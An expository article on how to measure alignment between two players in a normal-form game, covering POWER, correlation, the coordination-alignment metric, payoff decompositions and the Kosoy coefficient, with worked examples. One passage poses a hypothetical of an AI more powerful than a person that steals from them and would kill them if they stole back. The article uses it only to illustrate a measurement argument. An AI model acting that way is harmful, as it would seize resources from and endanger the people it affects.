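# Measuring how aligned two players are in a game: the 2021 proposals of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, and the replies

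## The question and the requirements set for an answer

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In a constant-sum game, such as chess, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one player can gain only if another loses. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff, as when two friends have lost each other in a crowd and care only about meeting again. Most situations lie between these two extremes, and a measure of alignment would express their position as a number.

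In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner looked for a way to measure how aligned two players in a game are, and put the problem to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI). Turner was mentoring Stavrianos in a research programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They wanted to understand when AI systems would take power away from people, but their question applies to any two players, and most replies treated it as plain game theory.

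### Three small games

A normal-form game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. With two players and two strategies each, the game fits in a table of four cells. One player picks the row and the other picks the column, neither knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

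| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two coins match and the column player wins if they differ. The payoffs always add up to 0, so it is a zero-sum game, a special case of a constant-sum game. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

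A strategy profile is one strategy, possibly randomised, for every player. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players pick a side without randomising, because the loser would always want to switch. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. The stag hunt has one equilibrium where both players hunt stag, another where both hunt hare, and a third, randomised one where each hunts stag three times in four.

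The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both fall between the ends of the range. Most people would probably place the stag hunt nearer to common payoffs, because the two hunters have the same favourite outcome, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player's favourite outcome is the other's worst. The hard part is turning that impression into a number.

### Attainable utility and POWER

Stavrianos and Turner came to the problem through earlier work on power. An agent's attainable utility is the most utility it could get from its situation. It depends on the agent's goal and abilities. In one of Turner's examples, a flood that covers a forest makes the deer less likely to survive and the fish more likely to. Power in the everyday sense is less tied to one goal, since money or freedom of movement helps with almost anything. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019)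 therefore defines POWER as an agent's attainable utility averaged over the goals it might have.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which a single agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. To calculate the POWER of a state, they take the best discounted total the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They then subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and multiply by (1−γ)/γ, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. POWER also depends a lot on the choice of goals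 to average over. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the maximum POWER if the only goal considered is to be in that dead end.

Other agents complicate this, because what one player can achieve depends on what the rest do. In March 2021 Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, gave the example of a team project, where a member's prospects depend heavily on whether the teammates follow that member's every instruction, commit sabotage, or pursue their own aims. He defined a player's POWER as the highest expected payoff the player could obtain while the other players' strategies stay fixed, again averaged over the player's possible goals. Formally this is a Bayesian game, in which chance first assigns each player a "type" that determines the player's goal, and everyone knows the odds. In the three tables above each player has a single known goal, so there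 is nothing to average, and a player's POWER is the payoff from a best response.

### The constant-sum theorem

The post's main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when the strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. A player's POWER is the expected payoff from responding as well as possible, so it can never be lower than the payoff the player actually expects. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i and add up over all players:

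Σ POWERᵢ ≥ Σ E[uᵢ] = E[Σ uᵢ] = c

The last step holds because the payoffs sum to c in every outcome. The inequality becomes an equality only if no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. If both players show heads, the row player gets +1 and the column player could get +1 by switching to tails, so total POWER is 2. The total is also 2 in the other three cells, because the winner has +1 and the loser could get it by switching. At the equilibrium, where both randomise evenly, neither player can expect more than 0 from any strategy, so the total is 0. If the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's POWER is |2q − 1| and the column player's is |2p − 1|. Each player's POWER therefore depends only on the other player's mistakes. A row player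 who corrects a bias from three heads in four to one in two leaves their own POWER unchanged and lowers the column player's from 1/2 to 0.

A researcher posting as adamShimi was underwhelmed by the theorem, and commented on Stavrianos's post that it cleanly formalized something he found pretty obvious, that a player who gets better at a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that neither the definition nor the theorem had been obvious to him. He had first thought of measuring a player's power by assuming that everyone else would work against whatever goal the player had. In matching pennies, that would give each player a POWER of 0 however badly the opponent played. The right counterpart to the state in a single-agent problem turned out to be the other players' actual strategies. Turner also didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it, because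 he expected total POWER in a constant-sum game to be the same for every strategy profile, not only at equilibrium.

After Turner's reply, adamShimi reread the post and found a point he had missed. As he now understood it, Turner's original intuition had treated POWER as something like "will this player win", when it means how well the player could do if everything else stayed the same. In that sense two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, although only one of them will. This left adamShimi "a bit more excited", but he maintained that a definition and one theorem needed a better account of why anyone should care. That criticism seems about right, since the inequality follows almost at once from the definition. The more interesting point is that total POWER falls as play improves. Another commenter in the same thread found this perverse, because it means the players collectively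 have the most power when they all play badly. Turner also acknowledged that the definition leaves out a kind of power. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver who credibly promises to tear off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. A measure that holds the other player's strategy fixed cannot capture that influence.

### From scarce power to alignment

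adamShimi had wanted to see more of an idea that the post left mostly to its closing notes. Stavrianos calls it power-scarcity, meaning that in games with several players, when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. He suspected that constant-sum games were at one end of a spectrum and common-payoff games at the other. In common-payoff games, he expected total POWER to equal the sum of what each player would have in the best case, so that no player's POWER would reduce another's. Asked in the comments whether scarcity held outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos and Turner answered that they conjectured it did but had proved only the constant-sum case.

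The other two tables show some of what a general result would have to cover. In the prisoner's dilemma, total POWER is 6 when both players cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect, which is the equilibrium. So it shrinks as the players take their opportunities, much as in matching pennies. In the stag hunt, total POWER is 8 when both hunt stag and 6 when both hunt hare, and both outcomes are equilibria. Equilibrium play therefore does not determine total POWER when payoffs don't add up to a constant.

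Stavrianos's guess about common payoffs also needs a qualification, because it holds at the best profile but not at every equilibrium. Take a game that pays both players 2 if they both choose left, 1 if they both choose right and 0 otherwise. When both choose right, neither can get more than 1 by switching, so total POWER is 2, compared with 4 when both choose left. By June, Stavrianos and Turner were making the weaker claim that the profile with the highest common payoff is best for every player at once.

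Stavrianos and Turner now hypothesized that the scarcity of POWER depends on how aligned the players are. To state this hypothesis properly and test it, they needed a definition of alignment that applied to any game, but they had one only for the two extremes. They would then still have to find out whether alignment could be linked to POWER.

### What a measure should satisfy

On 8 June 2021 Stavrianos and Turner published a first set of conditions and their own candidate, the coordination-alignment metric. On 16 June Turner posted the problem as an open question with a fuller list. He offered the conditions as thoughts, not axioms, and invited readers to say if the question was ill-posed. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied with what commenters came to call the Kosoy coefficient.

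The basic condition is that constant-sum games should get the lowest value and common-payoff games the highest. Turner also assumed a bounded range, such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, which would make values from different games comparable.

He also asked that the score not change when each player's payoffs are rescaled separately. A positive affine transformation multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. It doesn't change that player's preferences, including those between gambles, so a measure that changes under it is responding to the units rather than the game. The June 8 conditions were looser. They required consistency under such transformations and included two possible ways to make this stricter. The measure could be an affine function of the players' payoffs, as their sum is, or it could be consistent when only one player's payoffs are transformed. If consistency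 means an unchanged score, as it did in Turner's later list, no useful measure can satisfy both, because doubling one player's payoffs generally changes the sum.

Separate rescaling is also a problem for the constant-sum extreme. The LessWrong essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* shows this with a version of matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so the total is always 1. If Alice's payoffs are multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob does. Neither player's preferences have changed, and in game theory it is still the same game, but it is no longer constant-sum. If each outcome is a point on a graph, with one player's payoff on each axis, the outcomes of a constant-sum game lie on a line that slopes downwards, and those of a common-payoff game lie on a line that slopes upwards. Rescaling can make either line steeper or flatter but cannot reverse the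 direction of its slope. Turner's conditions are compatible if the lowest score goes to every game that rescaling could turn into a constant-sum game, and the highest to every game that it could turn into a common-payoff game.

Turner's list originally included the idea that a measure might use only the players' orderings over lotteries between outcomes, not the numerical payoffs. He later withdrew this as "rather confused" without giving a reason. The reason was probably that an ordering over lotteries, if it meets the standard axioms of expected utility, already determines the payoffs up to a positive affine transformation. Using only that ordering would then be the same condition as invariance under separate rescaling. Using only the ranking of outcomes that are certain would be a different condition, because the measure would give the same result whether a player's top payoff was 4 or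 400.

Turner thought the measure would probably have to consider a strategy profile as well as the payoff table, because incentives can differ from one part of a table to another. In the stag hunt, for example, the row player's choice determines whether a column player who hunts stag gets 4 or 0, but a column player who hunts hare gets 3 regardless. Turner also wanted separate values for A's alignment with B and B's alignment with A. If A always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and B always defects, it seems reasonable to call A aligned with B but not B with A, and a single score for the pair could not show this difference.

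The June 8 post had already distinguished global measures, which depend on the game alone, from local measures, which depend on the game and a strategy profile. Local measures are simpler to construct because the profile shows which parts of the table matter, whereas a global measure must account for every cell, including ones that no sensible player would reach. Adding a rule that selects a "natural" profile for each game, such as the one with the highest total payoff, turns a local measure into a global one. Selecting the Nash equilibrium works for the prisoner's dilemma but fails for the stag hunt, which has more than one.

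Jonas Moss, a commenter on Turner's question, found a game for which the conditions contradict each other. Every cell of its payoff table reads 1, 1. The payoffs always add up to 2, so the game is constant-sum and should get the lowest score. The players also always receive the same payoff, so it is a common-payoff game and should get the highest. Moss favoured the highest, arguing that the world is as good as it could be whatever the players do. Another commenter thought the measure should be undefined here, and doubted that this was a game at all, since neither player's decision had any effect. Moss answered that it was a game, though a trivial one, like Snakes and Ladders.

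The contradiction arises only in games of this sort, because two players' payoffs cannot vary if they are equal in every cell and have a constant sum. But it also affects nearby games. Matching pennies played for a millionth of the stakes is still matching pennies, so it must keep the lowest score, and a common-payoff game with equally tiny stakes must keep the highest. As the stakes shrink towards zero, both payoff tables approach the table with 0 in every cell. Near that table, a very small change in the payoffs can therefore move a game from one end of the scale to the other under any measure that meets Turner's conditions.

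## Measures computed from the payoff table alone

A commenter called Dagon, replying to Turner's question *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, thought Turner's use of strategy profiles was backwards. In Dagon's view, the payoff table determines the alignment. Fixed-sum payoffs imply unaligned players, and common payoffs are what "aligned" means.

There is a good case for measuring alignment from the payoff table alone. If the payoffs count everything a player cares about, they already include any kindness or spite towards the other player. A parent who enjoys losing to a child at matching pennies is not in a zero-sum game, and a correct table would show that. With such feelings already counted, observing how people play would mostly add information about their skill. A player who shows heads every time gives the opponent easy wins, but through incompetence rather than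 goodwill. The table also exists before anyone plays, so a measure based on it can help someone who is still designing the rules. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) summarises decades of social science as showing that interaction depends fundamentally on how far the agents' payoffs align. It also notes that sorting two-by-two games by how each player ranks the outcomes yields 144 games, and that in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. A measure is therefore needed mostly for games between pure conflict and complete agreement.

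### Correlation between payoffs

The simplest proposal came from a commenter called aphyer, who suggested the correlation between the players' payoffs. Each cell of the table serves as one data point. Subtract each player's average payoff from that player's payoff in every cell, and write a for the row player's results and b for the column player's. The usual (Pearson) correlation is then

r = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²)

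In the prisoner's dilemma both averages are 1.5. The values of a, read along the rows of the table, are 0.5, −1.5, 1.5, −0.5, and those of b are 0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5. The products add up to −4 and each set of squares adds up to 5, so r is −0.8. Matching pennies has a correlation of −1, and the stag hunt has a correlation of 0.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, added that positive affine transformations of either player's payoffs leave the correlation unchanged. Correlation therefore meets Turner's conditions on rescaling and on the two extremes, except when one player's payoffs never vary, which makes it undefined. Someone else in the thread suggested that the measure should also be 0, its midpoint, for games in which neither player's choice affects the other's payoff, and correlation meets this condition too.

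Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, had already suggested using Pearson correlation or Spearman's version, which uses only the ranks of the payoffs. In the stag hunt, Spearman's correlation is 0.5 and Pearson's is 0, but Pearson's rises to 0.5 if a hare is worth 2 instead of 3. Zizzo also suggested dividing each payoff by the player's total over all cells and then applying a measure of income inequality, such as the Gini index, to every outcome. This works less well, because the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both score 0.5, and adding 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma lowers its score to 0.3 without changing either player's preferences.

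Turner replied that he and Stavrianos had already considered correlation and had three reservations. It is symmetric, whereas he wanted a separate value for each direction. It ignores how rationally the players behave. It also gives every cell equal weight. Anyone who shares Dagon's view can accept the second point, since leaving out conduct is the whole idea. The third is harder to dismiss. Turner illustrated it with this game:

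| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The row player does better with top and the column player with right, whatever the other does, so they end up at 2, 2, the best outcome for both. With these payoffs the correlation is still about 0.93, so the example gives little support to Turner's argument. Changing the bottom-left cell to −100, 0.9 lowers the correlation to about 0.43, and also changing the top-left cell to −1, −1 lowers it to about −0.07. In both changed games, top and right are still the best choices, and the players still end up at 2, 2.

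Moss similarly objected that a correlation over the table implicitly assumes that both players choose at random with equal probabilities, and asked why anyone would assume that. Zizzo argued against the opposite extreme of counting only equilibrium payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players get the same payoff when both defect, so the equilibrium alone would hide the conflict. This is a sound reason to give some weight to cells the players do not reach, but it does not show that those cells should all have the same weight.

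The weights can also come from actual play. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write programs that give extra rewards to pairs of AI agents learning to cook together in a simulated kitchen. They define incentive alignment as the average pairwise Pearson correlation between the agents' extra rewards over the time steps of an episode. This measure rose over successive rounds of reward design in three of the four kitchen layouts. It gives no weight to situations that never arise, but it depends on what the agents do as well as on their rewards.

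### The coordination-alignment metric

In their June 8 post, Stavrianos and Turner tried two simple measures before their main proposal, one of which was total utility. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the total is 2 plus the number of players who cooperate, so it tracks cooperation. In matching pennies it is always 0. But the total in a common-payoff game can be anything, so no particular value corresponds to full alignment.

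The other was covariance, the average of the products ab, weighted by the probability of each cell. If the players defect with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the covariance in the prisoner's dilemma is −2[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]. When both randomise evenly, it is −1, the same as in matching pennies. When neither randomises, the payoffs don't vary, so the covariance is 0 in any game, and certain cooperation gets the same score as certain defection.

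Their main proposal starts from social welfare. Citing a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, they treat it as a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, and for simplicity they give everyone equal weight. For any outcome x, two inequalities then hold:

Σ uᵢ(x) ≤ max Σ uᵢ ≤ Σ max uᵢ

The left term is the total payoff in outcome x. The middle term is the highest total in any single outcome. The right term is the total if every player could have their own favourite outcome at once. The first inequality, which they call the coordination inequality, holds because no outcome's total can exceed the highest total. The second, the alignment inequality, holds because no outcome gives a player more than that player's maximum.

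The gap in the coordination inequality is what the players lose by missing the best joint outcome. In a constant-sum game it is always zero, because every outcome has the same total. The gap in the alignment inequality is what they lose because their favourite outcomes differ. In a common-payoff game it is zero, because one outcome is everyone's favourite. The coordination-alignment metric α is this second gap with a minus sign:

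α = max Σ uᵢ − Σ max uᵢ

α is the highest combined payoff in any one outcome minus the sum of the two players' maximum payoffs, so it can never be above 0. It is 4 − 6 = −2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 − 2 = −2 in matching pennies. In the stag hunt it is 8 − 8 = 0, the maximum.

Stavrianos and Turner attribute the tie between the first two games to their arbitrary choice of payoff sizes. They are right, but this dependence on payoff size is also the metric's main weakness. Doubling the stakes in matching pennies changes α to −4, so α has no lowest value that constant-sum games could take. Constant-sum games are lowest only in a relative sense, in that all the welfare the players miss out on is due to misalignment and none to poor coordination.

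As Stavrianos and Turner note, α reaches its top value, 0, whenever one outcome is best for every player, which is true of many games without common payoffs. This is defensible for the stag hunt, because the hunters want the same outcome and their difficulty is trusting each other. It is less convincing when neither player's choice affects the other's payoff. Each player then picks their own best action, and α is 0 even though they have no shared interest.

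Rescaling one player's payoffs can also change α, which is a further problem. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't affect α, because the constant cancels out. But multiplying the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10 makes the highest total 30 and the sum of the maximum payoffs 33, so α changes from −2 to −3. The outcome with the highest total also changes, from mutual cooperation to the row player defecting while the column player cooperates.

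Stavrianos and Turner did not claim to have found the "one true alignment metric". They warned that adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, can change α drastically. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a third option, which pays both players 100 if they both choose it and −10 if only one does. α is now 0, although both players ignoring the new option and randomising between heads and tails is still an equilibrium. Stavrianos and Turner regarded this sensitivity as a problem for global measures in general. They also did not yet know how α related to the scarcity of POWER.

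Stavrianos and Turner suspected that a common principle might connect their welfare sum with Nash's bargaining solution, but they did not work it out. Nash's solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each gets without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 1. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 multiplies every such product by 10, so mutual cooperation remains the solution.

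### Comparing the players' choices

Two commenters avoided the problem of units by comparing the players' choices instead of the amounts at stake. In Templarrr's method, each player marks the cell they like best for each action the other could take. A player's alignment with the other is the fraction of their marked cells that the other also marked. The game's alignment is the number of cells both players marked divided by the number that at least one player marked. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players share one cell, mutual defection, so each is 50% aligned with the other and the game is 33% aligned. Matching pennies gets 0% and the stag hunt gets 100%.

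A shared cell is one where both players are giving a best response, so Templarrr's measure amounts to counting the Nash equilibria without randomisation. That seems an odd test of common interest, because the cell that gives the prisoner's dilemma its 50% is one that both players would like to leave. Another commenter, Forged Invariant, found two further counterexamples:

| First game | Left | Right |
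|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0.8, −1 |

| Second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

In the first game, the only equilibrium is 1, 1, which is the best outcome for both players, yet they are only 50% aligned. The second game gets 100%, but the players disagree about which of the two good outcomes they want. In one equilibrium, each plays for their own favourite two times in three, so they often fail to coordinate and each has an expected payoff of only 1/3.

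Templarrr conceded that the measure ignores randomised strategies and works better when players move in turn. The measure also fails at the extremes, because it gives 50% to any two-by-two game in which each player has an action that is better whatever the other does, even if the game is common-payoff or constant-sum.

Rafael Harth's proposal measures Bob's alignment with Alice by ranking Bob's actions twice, once by how well Alice does and once by how well Bob does, assuming that Alice sees Bob's action and responds as well as she can. The score is the similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice defects whatever Bob does. She does better if he cooperates and he does better if he defects, so the score is −1. In the stag hunt, both rankings put stag first, so the score is +1. In matching pennies, Alice can match whatever Bob shows, so his actions tie in both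 rankings and there is no order to compare.

Harth's measure can give the two players different alignments with each other, as Turner wanted. In Harth's example, Alice chooses a number x and Bob chooses a number y, each either 1 or 2. Alice's payoff is y + x and Bob's is y − x. Bob wants y to be high, which also helps Alice, so his alignment with her is +1. Alice wants x to be high, which hurts Bob, so her alignment with him is −1. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, the same as if the payoffs were unrelated.

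Harth also considered ranking a player's actions by how that player actually makes decisions, and rejected the idea with an example. A person builds an AI more powerful than they are, and each can steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the person loses 10. If the person steals, the AI kills them, a loss of 100. So the AI steals and the person doesn't. Now suppose the person becomes as powerful as the AI, and can also gain 2 by taking 10 from it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and under some decision theories two players who reason alike would cooperate. A measure based on the AI's decisions would now count it as aligned, although only the person's power has changed. A measure that ranks actions by payoffs would count it as unaligned as before. This is probably the best argument in the thread for ignoring players' decisions when measuring alignment, because it shows that cooperation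 can come from a balance of power without any concern for the other player.

### Splitting a game into conflict and common interest

The economists Demuynck, Seel and Tran proposed an index in *Measuring Competitiveness and Cooperativeness* (2019), two years before Turner asked his question. The final version appeared in 2022 as *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*. As for a correlation, they first subtract each player's average payoff, which gives a for the row player and b for the column player in each cell. They then split each cell into a zero-sum part, where the row player gets (a − b)/2 and the column player gets the same amount with the opposite sign, and a common-interest part, where both get (a + b)/2. The two parts add up to a and b, and no other split into a zero-sum and a common-interest game does so.

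The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt turn out to have the same zero-sum part. Here C stands for cooperating or hunting stag, D for defecting or hunting hare, and the row player's choice comes first:

| Outcome | Zero-sum part, both games | Common part, prisoner's dilemma | Common part, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **C, D** | −1.5, +1.5 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
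| **D, C** | +1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **D, D** | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The index is the zero-sum part's share of the total variation in payoffs:

index = Σ(a − b)² / 2Σ(a² + b²)

The index runs from 0 for common-interest games to 1 for zero-sum games, so a high value means conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the squares sum to 9 in the zero-sum part and 1 in the common part, which gives 0.9. In the stag hunt, both sums are 9, which gives 0.5. Matching pennies gets 1. The value for a prisoner's dilemma depends on its payoffs. In the one used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If it raised the other's by 10, the index would be about 0.6.

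When both players' payoffs vary equally, the index equals (1 − r)/2, so it ranks such games exactly as correlation does. The rankings can differ when one player's payoffs vary more than the other's. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 changes the index from 0.9 to about 0.58 for the prisoner's dilemma and from 1 to about 0.6 for matching pennies, but leaves the correlations unchanged. The index therefore fails Turner's rescaling condition. This matters less in an experiment with cash prizes, where both players' payoffs are at least in the same currency.

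In their online appendix, Demuynck and colleagues compare the index with the "coco value" of Kalai and Kalai (2013), which also combines a cooperative and a zero-sum part but assumes that players can pay each other. They give three games with the same coco value, 95 for one player and 145 for the other, but the index is about 0.51 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.997 for the third. With side payments, the players can always choose the largest total and divide it. The index is meant to show how hard it is to cooperate without side payments. The appendix also allows some strategies to have more weight than others, which would meet Turner's objection about equal weights, but someone would have to choose the weights.

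Demuynck and colleagues report that lower values of the index go with more cooperative behaviour in experiments. One test uses a contest that Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran in 1998, in which two players divided their resources between producing and fighting over the product. The index was 0.236 when extra fighting had a weak effect on the players' shares and 0.433 when it had a strong effect. Players fought more and earned less in the second version. Both figures appear to be wrong, because the calculation subtracts an average payoff of 2.5 where the payoff formula gives 50. The corrected values are about 0.40 and 0.62, in the same order. Comparing two settings is a weak test in any case, since any measure that rises with the rewards of fighting would pass.

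The index also gives sensible results in public goods games, where players can keep their money or put it in a shared pot. With four players, the index is 0.89 if each unit in the pot pays every player 0.4, and falls to 0.43 if each unit pays every player 0.75.

Other decompositions split the players' incentives instead of their payoffs. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, describe how every normal-form game divides into a potential part, where a single shared function tracks each player's incentive to switch, and a harmonic part, where any switch gives someone else a reason to counter it. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) divides games into four parts, one of which contains payoffs that don't affect a player's own choice. These methods can give very different results from the index. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player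 always gains 1 by switching to defection, so the number of defectors can serve as the shared function. The game is therefore purely potential, the kind that Zhou and colleagues associate with aligned interests. The loss of 2 that each defector inflicts on the other player doesn't affect this classification, because it gives neither of them a reason to switch.

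## Measures that depend on how the players act

The loss that a defector inflicts in the prisoner's dilemma may be the most important fact about the game for the player who bears it. Several replies to Turner therefore started from how a player's actions affect the other player's payoff.

### The case for judging by conduct

Turner defended this approach against Dagon using the stag hunt. Suppose you hunt stag with one of two possible partners. The first also hunts stag, and you both get 4. The second hunts hare instead, getting 3 and leaving you with 0. Turner thought the first partner was less unaligned with you. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so no measure computed from the table alone can tell the two partners apart.

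The work on power also supports measuring how players act. A's POWER depends on A's own payoffs and on the strategy B plays, so changing B's payoffs affects it only if B's strategy changes too. If the purpose of measuring alignment is to find out when other players will leave A with less, their actions are the natural thing to measure. Measuring actions also has a practical advantage, because an observer can see what B does to A without knowing what B wants or whether B has consistent preferences.

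### The Kosoy coefficient

Kosoy's measure compares the payoff that B gives A with the payoffs that B could have given A. With A's strategy held fixed, B's alignment with A is

k = (A's expected payoff − worst) / (best − worst)

Here "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest expected payoffs that any of B's strategies would have given A. The coefficient runs from 0, when B does A as much harm as possible, to 1, when B does A as much good as possible.

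In the prisoner's dilemma, B can give A either 2 or 0 if A cooperates, and either 3 or 1 if A defects. B's coefficient is therefore 1 if B cooperates and 0 if B defects, whatever A does. In the stag hunt, if A hunts stag, B's coefficient is 1 for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare. If A hunts hare, A gets 3 whatever B does, so A's best and worst payoffs are equal and B's coefficient is undefined.

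The coefficient is also undefined at the equilibrium of matching pennies, because A randomises evenly and expects 0 whatever B shows. Kosoy warned that this problem would be systematic. In a zero-sum game, if A's strategy makes B indifferent between heads and tails, A must also be indifferent to which one B shows. Kosoy suggested letting B choose after seeing A's strategy. If B can see A's coin, B can always give A either +1 or −1, and the coefficient is 0 when B plays to win.

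The measure meets two of Turner's other requirements. First, it can differ by direction. When A cooperates and B defects, A's alignment with B is 1 and B's alignment with A is 0. Second, it does not change when each player's payoffs are rescaled separately. A constant added to A's payoffs cancels out, as does a multiplier, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. B's payoffs do not appear in the formula. They matter only if one assumes something about B's behaviour, such as that B plays a best response or that both players are in equilibrium.

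Turner declared the open problem solved, "pending unforeseen complications", and described the coefficient as a measure of B's "impact alignment" with A. The copy of the question on his website, *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*, also credits Kosoy with the solution. Another commenter, gjm, thought Kosoy had answered a different question.

Kosoy's answer also changed Turner's mind about requiring every constant-sum game to have the lowest possible alignment. A selfless player can lose at matching pennies on purpose, and then scores 1. Turner accepted this and said he had not realised it beforehand. Constant-sum games are sure to get the lowest score only if B plays a best response, because in these games whatever is best for B is worst for A. In a common-payoff game, a best response scores 1.

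Assuming that B plays a best response gives the right scores at the extremes but very little between them. In a two-by-two game, if B strictly prefers one of its two actions, that action is either the better or the worse one for A, so B scores 1 or 0 unless the coefficient is undefined. The prisoner's dilemma gets 0, the same as matching pennies. The stag hunt gets 1 if A hunts stag more than three times in four, and 0 if A does so less often but at least sometimes. Turner had asked how to score two-by-two games that fall between the extremes, but the coefficient gives intermediate values only when B randomises. Turner considered it "a feature, not a bug" that the coefficient need not depend on B's payoffs, and another commenter liked the answer much less when those payoffs were used to restrict B's play.

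### When B cannot affect A

Turner suggested setting the coefficient to 1 whenever its denominator is zero. If B cannot affect A's payoff, B cannot act against A's interests, so B is trivially aligned. He first presented this as a fix for common-payoff games, but Kosoy pointed out that the denominator is usually not zero in those games. For example, if both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, a B who matches scores 1 and could have scored 0. Turner agreed and said he had been thinking of games like Moss's, in which every payoff is the same.

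Kosoy preferred to leave the coefficient undefined even for those games, since B could equally well be called maximally aligned or maximally opposed. The other games support Kosoy's position. If A hunts stag with even a tiny probability, a B who hunts hare scores 0, but under Turner's rule that score would jump to 1 when the probability reached zero. In matching pennies, a B who always shows heads scores 1 if A slightly favours heads and 0 if A slightly favours tails, so no score for the case where A favours neither would be consistent with both.

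### Kindness, skill and terrible options

Economists used a similar formula long before 2021. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) models people who help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. To measure B's kindness to A, Rabin subtracts an "equitable payoff" from the payoff B gives A, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs B could have given A. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs A could get from B's Pareto-efficient options. An option is Pareto-efficient if none of B's other options is better for one player and at least as good for the other. If the option that is worst for A is efficient, as in the prisoner's dilemma, Rabin's kindness equals the Kosoy coefficient minus 1/2. If B cannot affect A's payoff, Rabin sets kindness to 0, because B has no way to be kind or unkind.

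Rabin also uses B's belief about A's strategy, while Kosoy uses the strategy A actually plays. Suppose that in matching pennies, B expects A to show heads and shows tails in order to win, but A also shows tails. B has accidentally given A the best possible result, so B gets a Kosoy coefficient of 1 but was as unkind as the game allows by Rabin's measure.

Incompetence causes the same problem. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games that AI agents play on behalf of people. They apply the same worst-to-best scale to a player's own payoff and call the result the player's capability. B's Kosoy coefficient therefore equals B's capability in a common-payoff game and 1 minus B's capability in a constant-sum game. In matching pennies, a player who loses on purpose to help the other player and one who tries to win but plays badly can both score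 1. This is acceptable in a measure of impact, but it makes the coefficient a poor guide to how B would behave after some practice.

The Kosoy coefficient is also sensitive to options that nobody would take. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, show that if kindness is measured from the midpoint between the best and worst possible payoffs, adding a "murder/suicide" option that gives both players −100 makes every other choice look kind. Similarly, if B has such an option in the prisoner's dilemma and A cooperates, B can give A 2, 0 or −100. The coefficient for defecting is then 100/102, or about 0.98, although B's action is the same as before.

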